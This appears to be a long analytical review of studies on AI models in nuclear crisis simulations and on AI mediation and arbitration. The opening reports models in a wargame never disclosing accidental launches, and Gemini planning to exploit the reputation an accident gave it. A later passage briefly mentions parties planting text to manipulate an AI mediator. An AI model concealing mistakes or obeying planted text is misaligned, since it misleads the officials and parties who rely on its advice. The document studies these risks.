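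All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game. The accident rule caused the other two cases by turning less severe choices by GPT-5.2 into attacks on cities. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes in the other. Its written reasoning described those strikes as "strictly limited to military targets".

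Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The models were prompted to consider telling the opponent, but none ever did. Their opponents treated the accidents as deliberate, and in one game Gemini wrote that it would exploit the reputation for recklessness an accident had given it. The failure to disclose accidents may be the most worrying result for anyone who wants an AI adviser in a crisis, because a good adviser would surely raise the option of saying at once that a missile had gone off by mistake.

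### What it took to win

The rules of the game explain much of this behaviour. On every turn, the side with the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A five-point lead won the game outright, and if time ran out, the side that was ahead won. A side that conceded therefore lost territory unless its opponent conceded at least as much.

In one game between two copies of Claude, the copy playing Alpha was behind by 3.95 points on the fifth turn and close to defeat. Two turns later, it issued a strategic threat while its opponent chose a milder nuclear threat. The gap of 500 between these moves on the escalation ladder reversed the game, and Alpha won.

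Another rule rewarded the first use of a nuclear weapon. A strategic threat earned no more territory than an ordinary nuclear threat until one side had used a tactical weapon, after which it counted in full. Nuclear combat destroyed both sides' forces, but civilian deaths had no effect on who won. Each scenario also encouraged escalation by describing defeat or retreat as a disaster. In the scenario where Gemini launched its all-out attack, the models were told that whichever side struck first would probably survive, and that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation".

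Payne calls the unused concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". He suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that a player trying to win had no use for concessions. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether the same models would recommend a compromise in talks where both sides could gain from one. Humans might have avoided the concessions too, but none played under these rules.

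The rules don't fully explain the results, since models behaved very differently under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself in a scenario about the loyalty of allies, the game ran for all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini had reached the level of a nuclear demonstration by the fifth turn.

### What a deadline changes

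Twelve of the games had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns, and nine could run for up to 40. GPT-5.2 escalated much further when there was a deadline. Its median peak on the ladder was 175 (moving tactical weapons forward) in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. It reached the level of tactical use in one of six open-ended appearances and in all eight with a deadline. Against the other models, it won none of its four open-ended games and six of its eight games with a deadline. The average level of Claude's and Gemini's actions hardly changed.

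GPT-5.2's opponents were unprepared. Based on GPT-5.2's record, Gemini treated its nuclear warnings as bluffs until the turn when GPT-5.2 struck. An official who had used GPT-5.2 for months of ordinary diplomacy could make the same mistake by assuming its advice would stay calm in an emergency.

Games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadlines are not the only possible cause. In one, the opponent was plotting to overthrow the government, and the prompt included the phrase "all options must be considered". The clearest evidence that the deadline itself mattered comes from a milder story about mining rights. On the fifteenth and last turn, GPT-5.2 was behind, wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. Payne also mentions, without giving a count, that GPT-5.2 had held back in the first-strike scenario when nothing enforced the deadline.

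Payne's explanation is that training on human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers, gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation but not an absolute ban. That may be right, but a deadline in a game also means that nobody can retaliate after the last turn, so a reckless final move has no later consequences. In a real crisis, countries can still retaliate after an ultimatum expires.

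The models were also under no real time pressure. The deadline existed only in the story, and they went through the same steps on the last turn as on the first. The simulation therefore tested whether a model gives different advice when it is told that time is running out, not whether people or machines think worse in a hurry.

### One decision at a time

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, took almost the opposite approach. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 concern escalation and the rest concern arms control, stopping other states' nuclear programmes, or acquiring nuclear weapons. The team then made 9,514 prompts from the scenarios by changing the country that needs advice and adding sentences to the story. Eight models answered each prompt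 five times, giving about 380,000 responses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models than the ones in this test, which was published in August 2026.

In the escalation scenarios, the models must recommend one of five options: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a nuclear threat, or the use of nuclear weapons. The researchers did not tell the models to win, and there is no correct answer.

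The models recommended one of the two nuclear options in 8% to 23% of responses. Baidu's ERNIE had the lowest rate and GLM, another Chinese model, the highest. Nearly all of these responses recommended only threats. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

The same model often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts, with rates ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Part of this variation was deliberate, because the researchers used a setting that makes a model's word choices more random and shuffled the order of the options each time. Still, an official who asked only once could not tell that asking again might have produced the opposite advice.

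Consistent advice is not necessarily cautious. Gemini gave the most consistent answers and recommended no escalation in 58% of responses, more than any other model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often (1.9%).

When the researchers changed the question to say that the state's survival was at risk and to mention a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, the rate of nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. The rate varied more with the country receiving the advice, averaging 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine.

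A model's behaviour in a crisis also did not predict its answers on arms control. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. The answer format may partly explain this. When Jensen and colleagues repeated some arms control questions and added the option "None of the above", the models chose it in 14 of 24 responses, and each time they proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

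### Why nuclear use looks common in one study and rare in the other

A reader could conclude from the headline figures alone that AI models almost always use nuclear weapons (Payne) or that they almost never do (Jensen and colleagues).

| | Payne | Jensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The model's role | Leads a state | Advises a state |
| The other side | Another model, which reacts | A fixed description |
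| Decisions in a row | About 16 on average | 1 |
| Effect of escalating | Gains territory | None |
| What the headline rate counts | Games | Answers |

The last row accounts for a surprising amount of the difference. A rare choice becomes likely if there are enough opportunities to make it. If each decision has a chance p of going nuclear, the chance that this happens at least once in n decisions is

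1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An average game had about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision had a 2% chance of being nuclear, 47% of games would include at least one nuclear decision. At 8%, 92% would. Decisions in a real game are not independent, because one side's strike provokes the other, but the calculation shows how a low rate per decision can become a high rate per game.

Payne's results look less extreme when counted by decision. He lists 28 choices at 450 or above that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also made such a choice on the final turn of every game, the total would be at most 70 out of about 650, or 11%. That is still well above the benchmark's rate of nuclear use, although the 11% includes strategic threats. The difference remains large for nuclear actions of any kind, including warnings, which made up at least 268 choices, or about 41%, compared with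 8% to 23% in the benchmark.

The differences in the other rows of the table probably explain the rest of the gap. In the game, a model that held back lost territory to an opponent that did not, and then had to decide again from a worse position. This never happens in the benchmark, because each answer ends the exercise. In a real crisis the other side also responds, but nobody keeps score by who was more violent. Neither study measures how often AI would recommend nuclear weapons in reality.

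### The language in which a model reasons

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested whether the language of a prompt affects the advice a model gives. Nine models advised a fictional country, Alpha, in the last round of a board game. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and a launch destroys the other country and wins the game immediately, with no possibility of retaliation. The prompt says that Alpha's leaders expect to win and does not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent used the board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

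Each model received the question 30 times in each of four languages, in three situations. Alpha was winning easily, level with its rival, or losing badly. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its advice the most:

| Alpha's position | Launches, English prompt | Launches, Japanese prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | 40% | 0% |
| Level | 93% | 17% |
| Losing | 97% | 90% |

Two other Claude models and Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 also launched less often in Japanese, though not in every situation. The other five models showed no such effect, but four of them launched almost every time in every language, which left little room for a difference.

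A further test separated the language of the question from the language of the reasoning. When Touchent asked Sonnet in English but told it to reason in Japanese, it launched in 37% of runs in which Alpha was already winning. When he told it to reason in English, it launched in 93%. The rate was 40% in the main experiment, which used the same English prompt with no instruction about reasoning. Adding an apparently harmless instruction to reason in English therefore more than doubled the launch rate.

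Touchent suggests that Japanese texts about nuclear weapons focus on the victims, and that reasoning in Japanese brings those associations into the decision. Sonnet did refer to moral costs and millions of lives far more often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. In English, it launched in only one of the 13 runs where it used moral vocabulary, compared with 11 of the 17 where it did not. But the model might mention morality because it is already leaning against a launch. Sonnet's launch rate also fell to zero in French when Alpha was winning, but Gemini Pro launched every time in French, so switching languages is not a dependable safeguard.

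The setting favoured a strike even more than Payne's did, since launching always won and carried no risk. The launch rates therefore do not estimate what these models would recommend in a war. They do show that two allied governments could put the same question to the same system, one in English and one in Japanese, and receive opposite advice without either knowing why.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies. In the benchmark, it recommended nuclear use in under 2% of escalation responses. In the crisis game, it rarely approached nuclear use without a deadline and always reached that level with one. In the board game, it launched in 93% to 100% of runs. Calling a model cautious or aggressive in a crisis therefore means very little without describing the crisis.

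### Emergencies without an opponent

The findings about escalation are of little use for judging AI advice in a natural disaster, because a flood does not respond to threats. The findings about unstable answers may be more relevant. Suppose an official must decide whether to evacuate a town. If the AI system recommends evacuation on the first attempt and waiting on the second, the official needs to know that either the evidence is balanced or the system is unreliable. A sentence such as "lives are at stake", which is true of almost every emergency, might also change the advice. None of the three studies tested this.

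AI advice on emergencies is easier to test than advice on imaginary nuclear crises, which have no known correct answer, because people know which streets flooded. Researchers could give a model the river levels and forecasts that officials had on a particular night, ask whether to evacuate, and compare the answer with what happened. They would need to count unnecessary evacuations as well as missed ones, because evacuating a hospital for a flood that never comes can also cause deaths, and residents may ignore the next warning. They would also have to choose disasters that happened after the model was trained, because its training data might otherwise include the outcomes.

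### A person between the advice and the decision

None of these studies had a person receive the advice and decide what to do with it. That situation matters most in practice, since seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have pledged in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear use. An official might reject a reckless recommendation in seconds. A cautious recommendation might also persuade a frightened official not to strike. Or the recommendation could anchor the discussion, like the settlement figure that one mediator saw stall a negotiation. The simulations can't show which of these outcomes is most common.

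The 2026 studies also can't show whether AI would advise worse than the people who do the job now, because they have no human comparison group. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a US-China wargame and found that the models could be more aggressive. That year, Rivera and colleagues also found that most models escalated in conflicts between invented countries, in rare cases to nuclear use. Those models are now obsolete, and Lamparth's wargame had no nuclear options, so these two studies are better read as the origin of the concern than as evidence about current systems.

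The newer studies do establish that the person who writes the prompt can change the advice without meaning to. A staff officer might mention a deadline, add that the country's survival is at stake, or ask for the analysis in English. In the studies, each of these made at least one model much more likely to recommend nuclear threats or strikes. Time pressure makes this worse because it puts a deadline into the prompt and leaves less time for anyone to notice how the deadline changed the answer.

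Some of the checking can be fast, because a computer can run the same question many times in parallel. A crisis team could ask the model 20 times, with and without the deadline, in two languages and from the opponent's point of view, and show the official how the answers varied. A split of 12 answers recommending a threat and eight recommending talks is more useful than one confident paragraph. Repeating the question would not catch an error that the model makes every time, so the team would also need a person who has time to disagree, or who formed a view before reading the model's answers.

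Researchers could test supervised AI advice by running the same crisis exercise with many teams of experienced officials, only some of which have an AI adviser. Some teams would get an hour to decide and others ten minutes. The researchers could plant a bad recommendation for some of the teams with an adviser and count how often they follow it. If teams with ten minutes follow the bad advice much more often than teams with an hour, then human control is weakest in the situations where governments most want to rely on it.

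## Whether an AI-made settlement can be legitimate

If the homeowner pays the builder $13,000 only because a lawyer would cost more, the homeowner has accepted the result, but that does not make it legitimate. The result is legitimate only if the homeowner would have a reason to accept it even if resisting it were free. People often put up with unfair decisions they cannot afford to fight, and they sometimes defy fair ones. A survey can measure how many people would accept a machine's decision, but those people may be wrong about how the machine reached it.

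An unhappy party could have such a reason if it consented, the procedure was fair, the decision rests on reasons the party can share, or the outcome is good.

### Consent

With an AI mediator, the parties consent at the end, when they can read the terms. This is the strongest form of consent, and the AI's main duty is not to undermine it. A signature does much less to make a settlement legitimate if the mediator misled one of the parties, for example by falsely telling a builder that a homeowner was about to sue.

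Someone who delegates a negotiation to an AI consents earlier, and with less knowledge of the terms, than someone who approves the final settlement. A homeowner who authorises an agent to pay a builder up to $12,000 to settle a dispute has agreed to any lower price, but probably not to a public apology that the agent offered because it cost no money. The homeowner may still have to honour the deal out of fairness to the builder, who relied on it in good faith, even though the homeowner never agreed to apologise.

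Parties to arbitration consent before they know the outcome, whether the arbitrator is a human or an AI. If they want a human, they can usually choose the person after the dispute has started. But a contract signed in 2026 that names a company's AI arbitrator commits both sides to whichever model the company is running when a dispute arises, perhaps in 2031, so they have consented to the company more than to a particular decision-maker. The contract could specify a model version, but by 2031 that version would be badly out of date.

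### A fair procedure

A fair procedure lets each side correct mistakes and put its case to someone with no stake in the result. AI can do parts of this very well. It can read every page that both sides submit, and it is equally patient with both. Meliniotis (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, an article about construction disputes in England, accepts that a program could hold both sides to the same rules and deadlines, but denies that it could judge when fairness calls for an exception. Current models discuss exceptions sensibly, so judging them is probably not the main difficulty.

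Parties find it harder to know whether an AI system considered what they told it. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, imagines a state government that receives 15,000 responses about healthcare in English, Spanish and Mandarin, which an AI system condenses into five pages. Many of the Spanish responses concerned undocumented residents, but the report files them under "access and affordability". It also presents a split between supporters of rural clinics and supporters of urban hospitals as broad agreement on more infrastructure. Hardly anyone could notice these errors, because checking the report would mean reading the responses. Weinberg proposes showing each participant how the system categorised their contribution and letting them flag errors. That would catch the misfiled concern, but perhaps not the false agreement, which people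 could detect only by comparing many responses.

When two AI delegates negotiate a settlement, the procedure may be unfair even if both behave perfectly. In Anthropic's market experiment, people with a weaker agent got worse prices and did not seem to notice, so they saw no reason to complain.

A simple algorithm can make fair decisions. In England's online system for money claims, a defendant may admit a debt but ask for time to pay, and an algorithm then sets the instalments. The defendant has already admitted owing the money, the remaining question is mostly arithmetic, and either party can ask a judge to reconsider. A dispute about whether a builder's work was defective lacks the first two safeguards, and has the third only if someone provides for human review.

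### Reasons that people can share

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that an agreement's authority depends on how people reach it. They must be free from coercion and open to being persuaded by one another's arguments. He called this communicative action and contrasted it with strategic action, in which people only try to get their own way. Two groups might agree to the same terms after an open argument or after a threat, but only the open argument gives the people bound by those terms a chance to test the reasons for them.

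Meliniotis explains that, under the theory, a decision-maker in court must answer the parties' arguments with a justification that even the loser could in principle regard as reasonable.

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the Habermas Machine rests on a misreading of Habermas. He relies on a 2022 article in which Habermas calls consensus "unattainable". On this reading, people who deliberate must be open to agreement but need not reach it, and any decision, the topics and the procedure itself stay open to later challenge.

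His first objection is that the participants never argue with each other, so nobody has to defend a view to someone who rejects it. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) call the result "deliberation without citizens" in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*. In *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra adds that disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand what others value. Sætra also points out that DeepMind's trial did not measure whether participants came to respect or trust each other more.

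The description is accurate, but participants do encounter other people's reasons indirectly, in a group statement that they then criticise. Working on that statement brought groups in DeepMind's trial closer together, but the trial cannot show whether people responded to better reasons or to smoother prose, a difference that would matter a great deal to Habermas.

Palomo Hernández's second objection is that the machine treats people's preferences as fixed and searches for the wording that best satisfies them, whereas deliberation should let people ask what they ought to want. Part of his evidence is out of date because it concerns the machine's 2022 predecessor, which added up people's predicted scores. Some participants also changed their minds, so their preferences were not fixed in practice. The objection still applies to the design, because the reward model was trained to predict what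 people would endorse rather than to judge which arguments should change their views.

His last main objection is that the machine treats agreement as the goal. A discussion between people can end with them finding that their positions are irreconcilable, but the machine always has to produce a winning statement. This is easier to fix than the other two problems, because a statement can record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which the developers mention as a possible use. But a system trained to win endorsement may produce a vague sentence that everyone likes instead of a precise account of the disagreement.

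He also criticises how DeepMind chose the questions. A language model generated them from examples the designers had written, and the designers then removed questions likely to provoke extremist or offensive replies. One example asked whether to "further increase" corporate taxes, which could suggest that they had already risen a lot. He acknowledges that the machine does not depend on this method, since participants could choose their own questions.

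### Fishkin's trilemma

The developers defend AI mediation by drawing on the political scientist James Fishkin, who argued that democracies want participation by as many people as possible, an equal voice for each, and careful deliberation, but that the three are hard to combine. A referendum gives many people an equal vote without much deliberation. An open online forum lets anyone join the discussion, but organised groups may dominate it. A small representative assembly can deliberate on equal terms, but it leaves out almost everyone else.

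AI might ease this trade-off, because a machine can read far more opinions than a human mediator and a voting rule can give each person's ranking equal weight. The developers concede that their format loses some of the trust, empathy and reciprocity that can grow when people meet. Their original design did not address the quality of participants' information, although they think AI could later help people check facts. They say the system should produce proposals for people to accept or reject, not binding policies.

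This defence compares AI-mediated consultation with no consultation at all, which may be the only alternative for most citizens, since they will never sit in a well-run assembly. That is a good reason to try the technology, but it does not answer Palomo Hernández's complaint that the activity being scaled up is not deliberation. When a thousand people each write to a machine, they gain participation, and perhaps equality, but lose most of the argument with one another.

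The objection matters less if a parliament then debates the machine's statement in public, because elected members can supply the missing argument. The objection would be decisive, or nearly so, if the statement became law directly, because most of the people it bound would have neither taken part nor consented.

It also matters less in private disputes. The homeowner and the builder are bargaining, which is strategic action in Habermas's sense, and they can settle at $13,000 for different reasons. An AI mediator therefore does not need to find reasons they share, but an AI that decides the dispute does, because the loser has not agreed to the terms and can fairly ask what justifies them.

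### Good outcomes

Perhaps the loser should accept an AI's decision simply because the AI decides well. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) quotes the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who argues that AI judges need only be as fair as human ones, not perfectly fair. If an AI made fewer mistakes than the available humans, insisting on a human would make more people lose cases they should have won.

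This argument works best where people can later check the result. A court can find out whether defendants released on bail came back for trial, and officials can find out whether an evacuated town flooded. In an emergency, legitimacy may also have to depend more on the outcome, because there is no time to ask residents for consent or hold a hearing. Contract disputes rarely allow such a check. For example, later events would not show whether $11,500 was the right figure for the builder's bill.

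A good record also gives the losing party only a limited reason to accept a particular decision. Suppose an AI arbitrator that is right 98% of the time rules against a homeowner in a dispute over a leaking gutter. An outsider should assume the ruling was probably right. But a homeowner who stood under the gutter while it leaked may have excellent evidence that it was wrong. The arbitrator's record is a reason to use it, but there still needs to be a way to correct its mistakes.

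For mediators and delegates, a good outcome is an even weaker basis for legitimacy. A delegate that gets a better deal than its principal wanted to make has still exceeded its authority, just as a friend who sells someone's car without asking has done wrong even if the price was excellent.

### The argument that judgment must be human

Meliniotis opposes using AI to decide disputes, but he doesn't claim that it would be bad at law. He expects errors such as invented cases to be temporary, and asks whether even a system that outperformed human judges could legitimately decide a dispute.

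Meliniotis describes judging as seeing which facts matter in a messy situation and committing to a view despite uncertainty, which Aristotle called practical wisdom. Drawing on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, he adds that a judge must be able to say sincerely that the decision is their best judgment of what justice requires. A program cannot do this, even when it is right, because it does not believe its own reasons. Yet the state may seize the loser's money to enforce the decision. Meliniotis concludes that a person must own the decision and answer for it, and that courts must be able to supervise the process instead of merely ratifying an output. He considers wisdom and empathy desirable but not essential, and written reasons optional, since English law lets parties agree to do without them.

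One reply is that human judges also have biases and sometimes invent their reasons after deciding. Meliniotis accepts this, but argues that human biases vary from judge to judge and a party can challenge a particular judge, whereas a widely used model repeats the same bias in every case. This is a good argument against relying on one model, but it does not show that the decider has to be human, because a choice among several independently tested models would reduce the problem.

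Another reply is that the responsibility he values is rather limited, because arbitrators are rarely liable for damages, however badly they decide. Meliniotis answers that an arbitrator who signs a decision still puts their name and professional reputation at risk. That gives the arbitrator a reason to be careful, which no program has in the same sense, though it does little to help a homeowner who has just lost $13,000.

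His argument depends most on the claim that a program cannot sincerely hold a view. People who think a loser is owed a correct, well-explained decision will not see why the decider's sincerity matters. Better models will not settle their disagreement with people who think a loser is owed another person's judgment, because no improvement in accuracy will satisfy the second group.

Meliniotis is more worried by human judges who use AI than by AI judges. He argues that an arbitrator who lets AI summarise the submissions, identify the issues and draft the reasons becomes the decision's publisher instead of its author, and that arbitrators who work this way will struggle to explain why anyone still needs them. He would allow AI to do clerical work and, at most, to help express conclusions the arbitrator has already reached. This rule would exclude the American Arbitration Association's current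 procedure. It also seems too strict, since human assistants have long summarised cases and written drafts for arbitrators who still made up their own minds.

### Whether the parties may choose any procedure they like

Meliniotis thinks that even the best legal argument for enforcing an AI's decision should fail. The argument is that companies can settle their disputes however they like, and already let outside numbers determine what they owe, for example when a contract ties interest to the Bank of England's base rate. They could treat an AI's output the same way. But the base rate is a fact that anyone can look up, whereas the AI would hear rival arguments and decide who is right.

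He would let a court enforce a settlement that both companies signed after reading an AI's proposal, but not a promise they made in advance to obey whatever the AI decided.

This may be the right rule for courts, but it does not release the companies from their promise to each other. If two neighbours toss a coin for a parking space, the loser has a reason to honour the result, even though the coin cannot understand the dispute. Two well-advised companies that knowingly choose an AI decider are in a similar position. Meliniotis can accept this and still hold that they should not get a court order, because a court that enforces a decision about legal rights does more than hold someone to a bet. His argument supports letting the state refuse enforcement much more strongly than it supports letting the loser ignore the decision.

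The appeal to free choice is weakest for consumers and employees. Meliniotis writes about commercial parties, who can negotiate a clause or take their business elsewhere. A phone customer usually cannot negotiate a clause, and rival companies may use the same one. A job applicant who needs a wage is in an even weaker position. The company also knows more than the customer because it sees the results of thousands of disputes rather than one, and it can choose the system that suits it.

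These problems do not rule out letting AI decide such cases. Someone with a $200 claim may have no other practical way to pursue it, and could benefit from a free decision within a day. But consent would mean more if the company asked for it after the dispute began, explained what the AI would do, and offered a human decision-maker at no extra cost. Even then, an employee who still works for the company might agree for fear of seeming difficult. An AI mediator raises fewer of these problems, as long as a customer who refuses its proposal is no worse off than before.

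### Letting AI find options and people justify them

Rivelli (2025), in *AIMED*, proposes a division of labour for ethical and policy decisions, based on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between discovering an idea and justifying it. People may use AI to help with discovery, but its output never counts as a reason for the decision. In Rivelli's view, a language model can display an argument, but only a person can assert it and take responsibility for it.

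The procedure has four stages:

1. Researchers use text-analysis software, with AI to help interpret the results, to map what people have written about the problem.
2. Experts choose the guiding principle, and an AI system turns it into several competing proposals. Each must be an explicit procedure that people can check step by step.
3. A committee of different people, working without AI, chooses, amends or rejects the proposals. It records its own reasons and any dissent.
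4. Officials monitor the results and revise or withdraw the policy if it does not work as expected.

The committee might simply approve whatever the AI suggests. Rivelli answers that members given competing proposals have to compare them, that flaws are easier to find in an explicit procedure than in persuasive prose, and that members must write a justification that does not appeal to the AI. These safeguards are sensible, but he has not tested them on real committees. The AI would still have considerable influence, because a committee that compares three proposals may never think of a fourth. A tired member could also ask a chatbot to write the justification that is supposed to be the member's own.

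An arbitrator could adapt the method, though Rivelli did not design it for private disputes. The AI might list four ways to resolve the dispute over the builder's bill, with the best argument for each, and leave the arbitrator to make the choice and write the reasons. This would save less time than having the AI draft the award, but the parties would know much more clearly whose judgment they had received.

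Pope Leo XIV also bases his position on human responsibility. He has warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring that responsibility, and has said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight. This requirement covers prison sentences and military strikes, but does not clearly cover a dispute over a gutter. It is also weaker than Meliniotis's requirement, since a person can oversee a decision without being its author.

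### Whether people find AI decisions fair

Experiments have repeatedly found that people consider human judges fairer than AI judges. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia called this difference the "human-AI fairness gap" in 2022, after asking people in the United States to rate imaginary cases about consumer arbitration, bail and sentencing. A hearing raised the ratings of both kinds of judge. In some comparisons, participants considered an AI judge that offered a hearing or an understandable decision as fair as a human judge who did not.

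According to Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy, the analysis attributed 29% of the gap to doubts about accuracy and only 2% to the feeling that the litigant had no voice. This is surprising, since people might be expected to miss human understanding most. If this exploratory result is right, much of the public's objection could fade as people learn that AI systems have become more accurate, though Meliniotis's objection would remain.

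Much of the research that Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy review predates advanced language models, but a newer experiment still found a gap in perceived fairness. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), 264 people evaluated a legal decision online. They rated both the procedure and the treatment of the people involved as significantly less fair when told that an AI, rather than a human, had made the decision. When told that a human and an AI had made it together, they rated it much like a human decision.

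The evidence is more favourable for AI mediators, probably because participants can refuse the result. In DeepMind's trial, participants usually felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Sætra sees a danger in such goodwill, because people who assume a machine's text is neutral may examine it less closely.

Knowing who gave a piece of advice can affect people's willingness to act on it more than what the advice says. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy describe experiments by Schneiders and colleagues in which people were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than from a lawyer when they did not know which was which. When the researchers revealed the source, people relied more on the lawyer.

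Participants in the court experiments judged imaginary cases, so they had nothing at stake, whereas legitimacy matters most to people who lose. Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, studied how people perceived decisions by lecturers or a supposed AI about who got which university course topic. Perceptions depended on whether the outcome was favourable, not on who had made the decision. Losing a lawsuit is much more serious than getting an unwanted topic. But if the finding extends to disputes, people who lose to an AI would be unhappy mainly because they lost, and a human judge would not make them much happier. Neither their dissatisfaction nor the winners' satisfaction would then be good evidence of whether the procedure was fair.

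*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of having a human review an algorithm's recommendation and make the final decision. In two experiments, 7,651 people evaluated decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Adding the human eliminated the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI decisions, even when the human barely examined the recommendation. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals.

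Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal human review makes people accept a seriously flawed automated process. The finding is awkward for institutions that present a human reviewer as the source of their legitimacy. For example, the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the AAA® AI Arbitrator* (2026) promises to preserve "the human judgment that gives the process legitimacy". The association keeps that promise only if the arbitrator really exercises judgment. But if people consider ten minutes of review as fair as ten hours, an arbitration provider could cut the review to ten minutes without losing their trust.

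## How the parties, the mediator or its operator can manipulate the outcome

People can feel that a rigged procedure was fair. When an AI system mediates, a party can lie about what it wants, the system can steer people towards a particular result, and the operator (the company or institution that runs the system) can give it aims the parties don't know about. Human mediators face the same lies and temptations, so the important question is whether AI makes manipulation easier or harder to catch.

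### Parties who misreport what they want

Suppose three people score two draft statements, X and Y, from 0 to 10, and the higher total wins. Two of them give X 6 and Y 4. The third gives X 3 and Y 6, so X wins by 15 points to 14. If the third reports 0 for X and 10 for Y, Y wins by 18 to 12, although nobody's opinion has changed. A majority vote would pick X either way, because it counts only which draft each person prefers.

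The Habermas Machine avoids this kind of exaggeration by using rankings, but people can game rankings too. In the earlier example of nine people and three drafts, the Schulze method picked A. Three of the nine prefer B to C and C to A, so A is their last choice. Suppose all three report C first, then B, then A:

| | Honest rankings | After the three misreport |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 6 to 3 | A wins 6 to 3 |
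| B against C | B wins 7 to 2 | C wins 5 to 4 |
| C against A | C wins 5 to 4 | C wins 5 to 4 |
| Group's statement | A | C |

C now beats both rivals, so the three voters get their second choice instead of their last. They have to coordinate, because A still wins if only one of them misreports, and A and C tie if two do. They also need a good idea of how the other six will vote.

The four people who wanted A now get their last choice. If they had foreseen this, they could have offered to rank B first, and B would have beaten each rival by 7 to 2. All seven people in that alliance prefer B to C. Strategic voting can therefore produce a compromise as well as prevent one, a possibility that Tessler and colleagues also acknowledge.

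### A limit on every voting rule

A different way of counting would not solve the problem. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that pick one winner from people's rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win, either the same person's favourite always wins or somebody can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking.

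The theorem does not cover votes between only two options, where majority voting gives nobody a reason to lie. It also assumes that people might rank the options in any order, which is not always true. Suppose five residents want to spend $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $60,000 and $90,000 on a playground, and each prefers amounts closer to their own. If the group adopts the middle figure, $30,000, the resident who wants $90,000 gains nothing by asking for $500,000. If it adopts the average instead, the same lie raises the budget from $42,000 to $124,000, which is closer to the $90,000 that resident wants.

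For AI mediators, the theorem means that any ranking system can sometimes be gamed. It does not establish how often the opportunity arises, whether people will notice it, or whether the result will be bad. Asking people to write opinions instead of ranking options does not avoid the problem, because Gibbard's proof covers any procedure that does not involve chance, whatever form people's input takes. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the proof does not strictly apply to them, but randomness alone does not give people a reason to be honest. It does make lying harder to plan, because someone who exaggerates an opinion to pull the group statement their way can't calculate what the next 16 drafts will say.

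Tessler and colleagues designed their system on the assumption that people are sincere. They expect that some participants could learn to manipulate it through repeated use, and they call for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to break a system. A company with a thousand disputes would get far more practice than a customer with one. The researchers also suggest showing participants how the system predicts they will rank the drafts so that they can correct mistakes, but dishonest participants could use the same predictions to test which lies work.

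A voting rule offers no protection against manipulation in a dispute between two parties. Suppose the homeowner would pay the builder up to $14,000, the builder would accept as little as $10,000, and an AI mediator proposes the midpoint of whatever limits they state. If both state their true limits, the mediator proposes $12,000. If the homeowner instead claims a limit of $11,000, the proposal falls to $10,500. But if the builder also bluffs and claims to need $13,000, the stated limits no longer overlap, and the mediator may conclude that no deal is possible. A party could also plant text in its submissions to manipulate the AI.

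Nobody can prove from a ballot alone that it is insincere. The operator has the best chance of noticing, because it records both what people wrote and how they voted. But a participant who argued for B and then ranked C first might be lying or might have changed their mind. Human mediators have the same difficulty. Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed 21 mediators, 13 of whom speak to each side privately, partly to ask awkward questions such as whether a party could really pay what it is offering. An AI mediator can ask those questions too, so it is probably not much easier to bluff than a human.

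### Choosing the winner by choosing the options

A mediator can also change the result even when the parties rank the drafts honestly. With the original nine rankings, A wins if the mediator leaves out C, B wins if it leaves out A, and C wins if it leaves out B. A mediator who can guess the rankings can therefore make any of the three drafts win by withholding one of the others, and a real majority will support the result.

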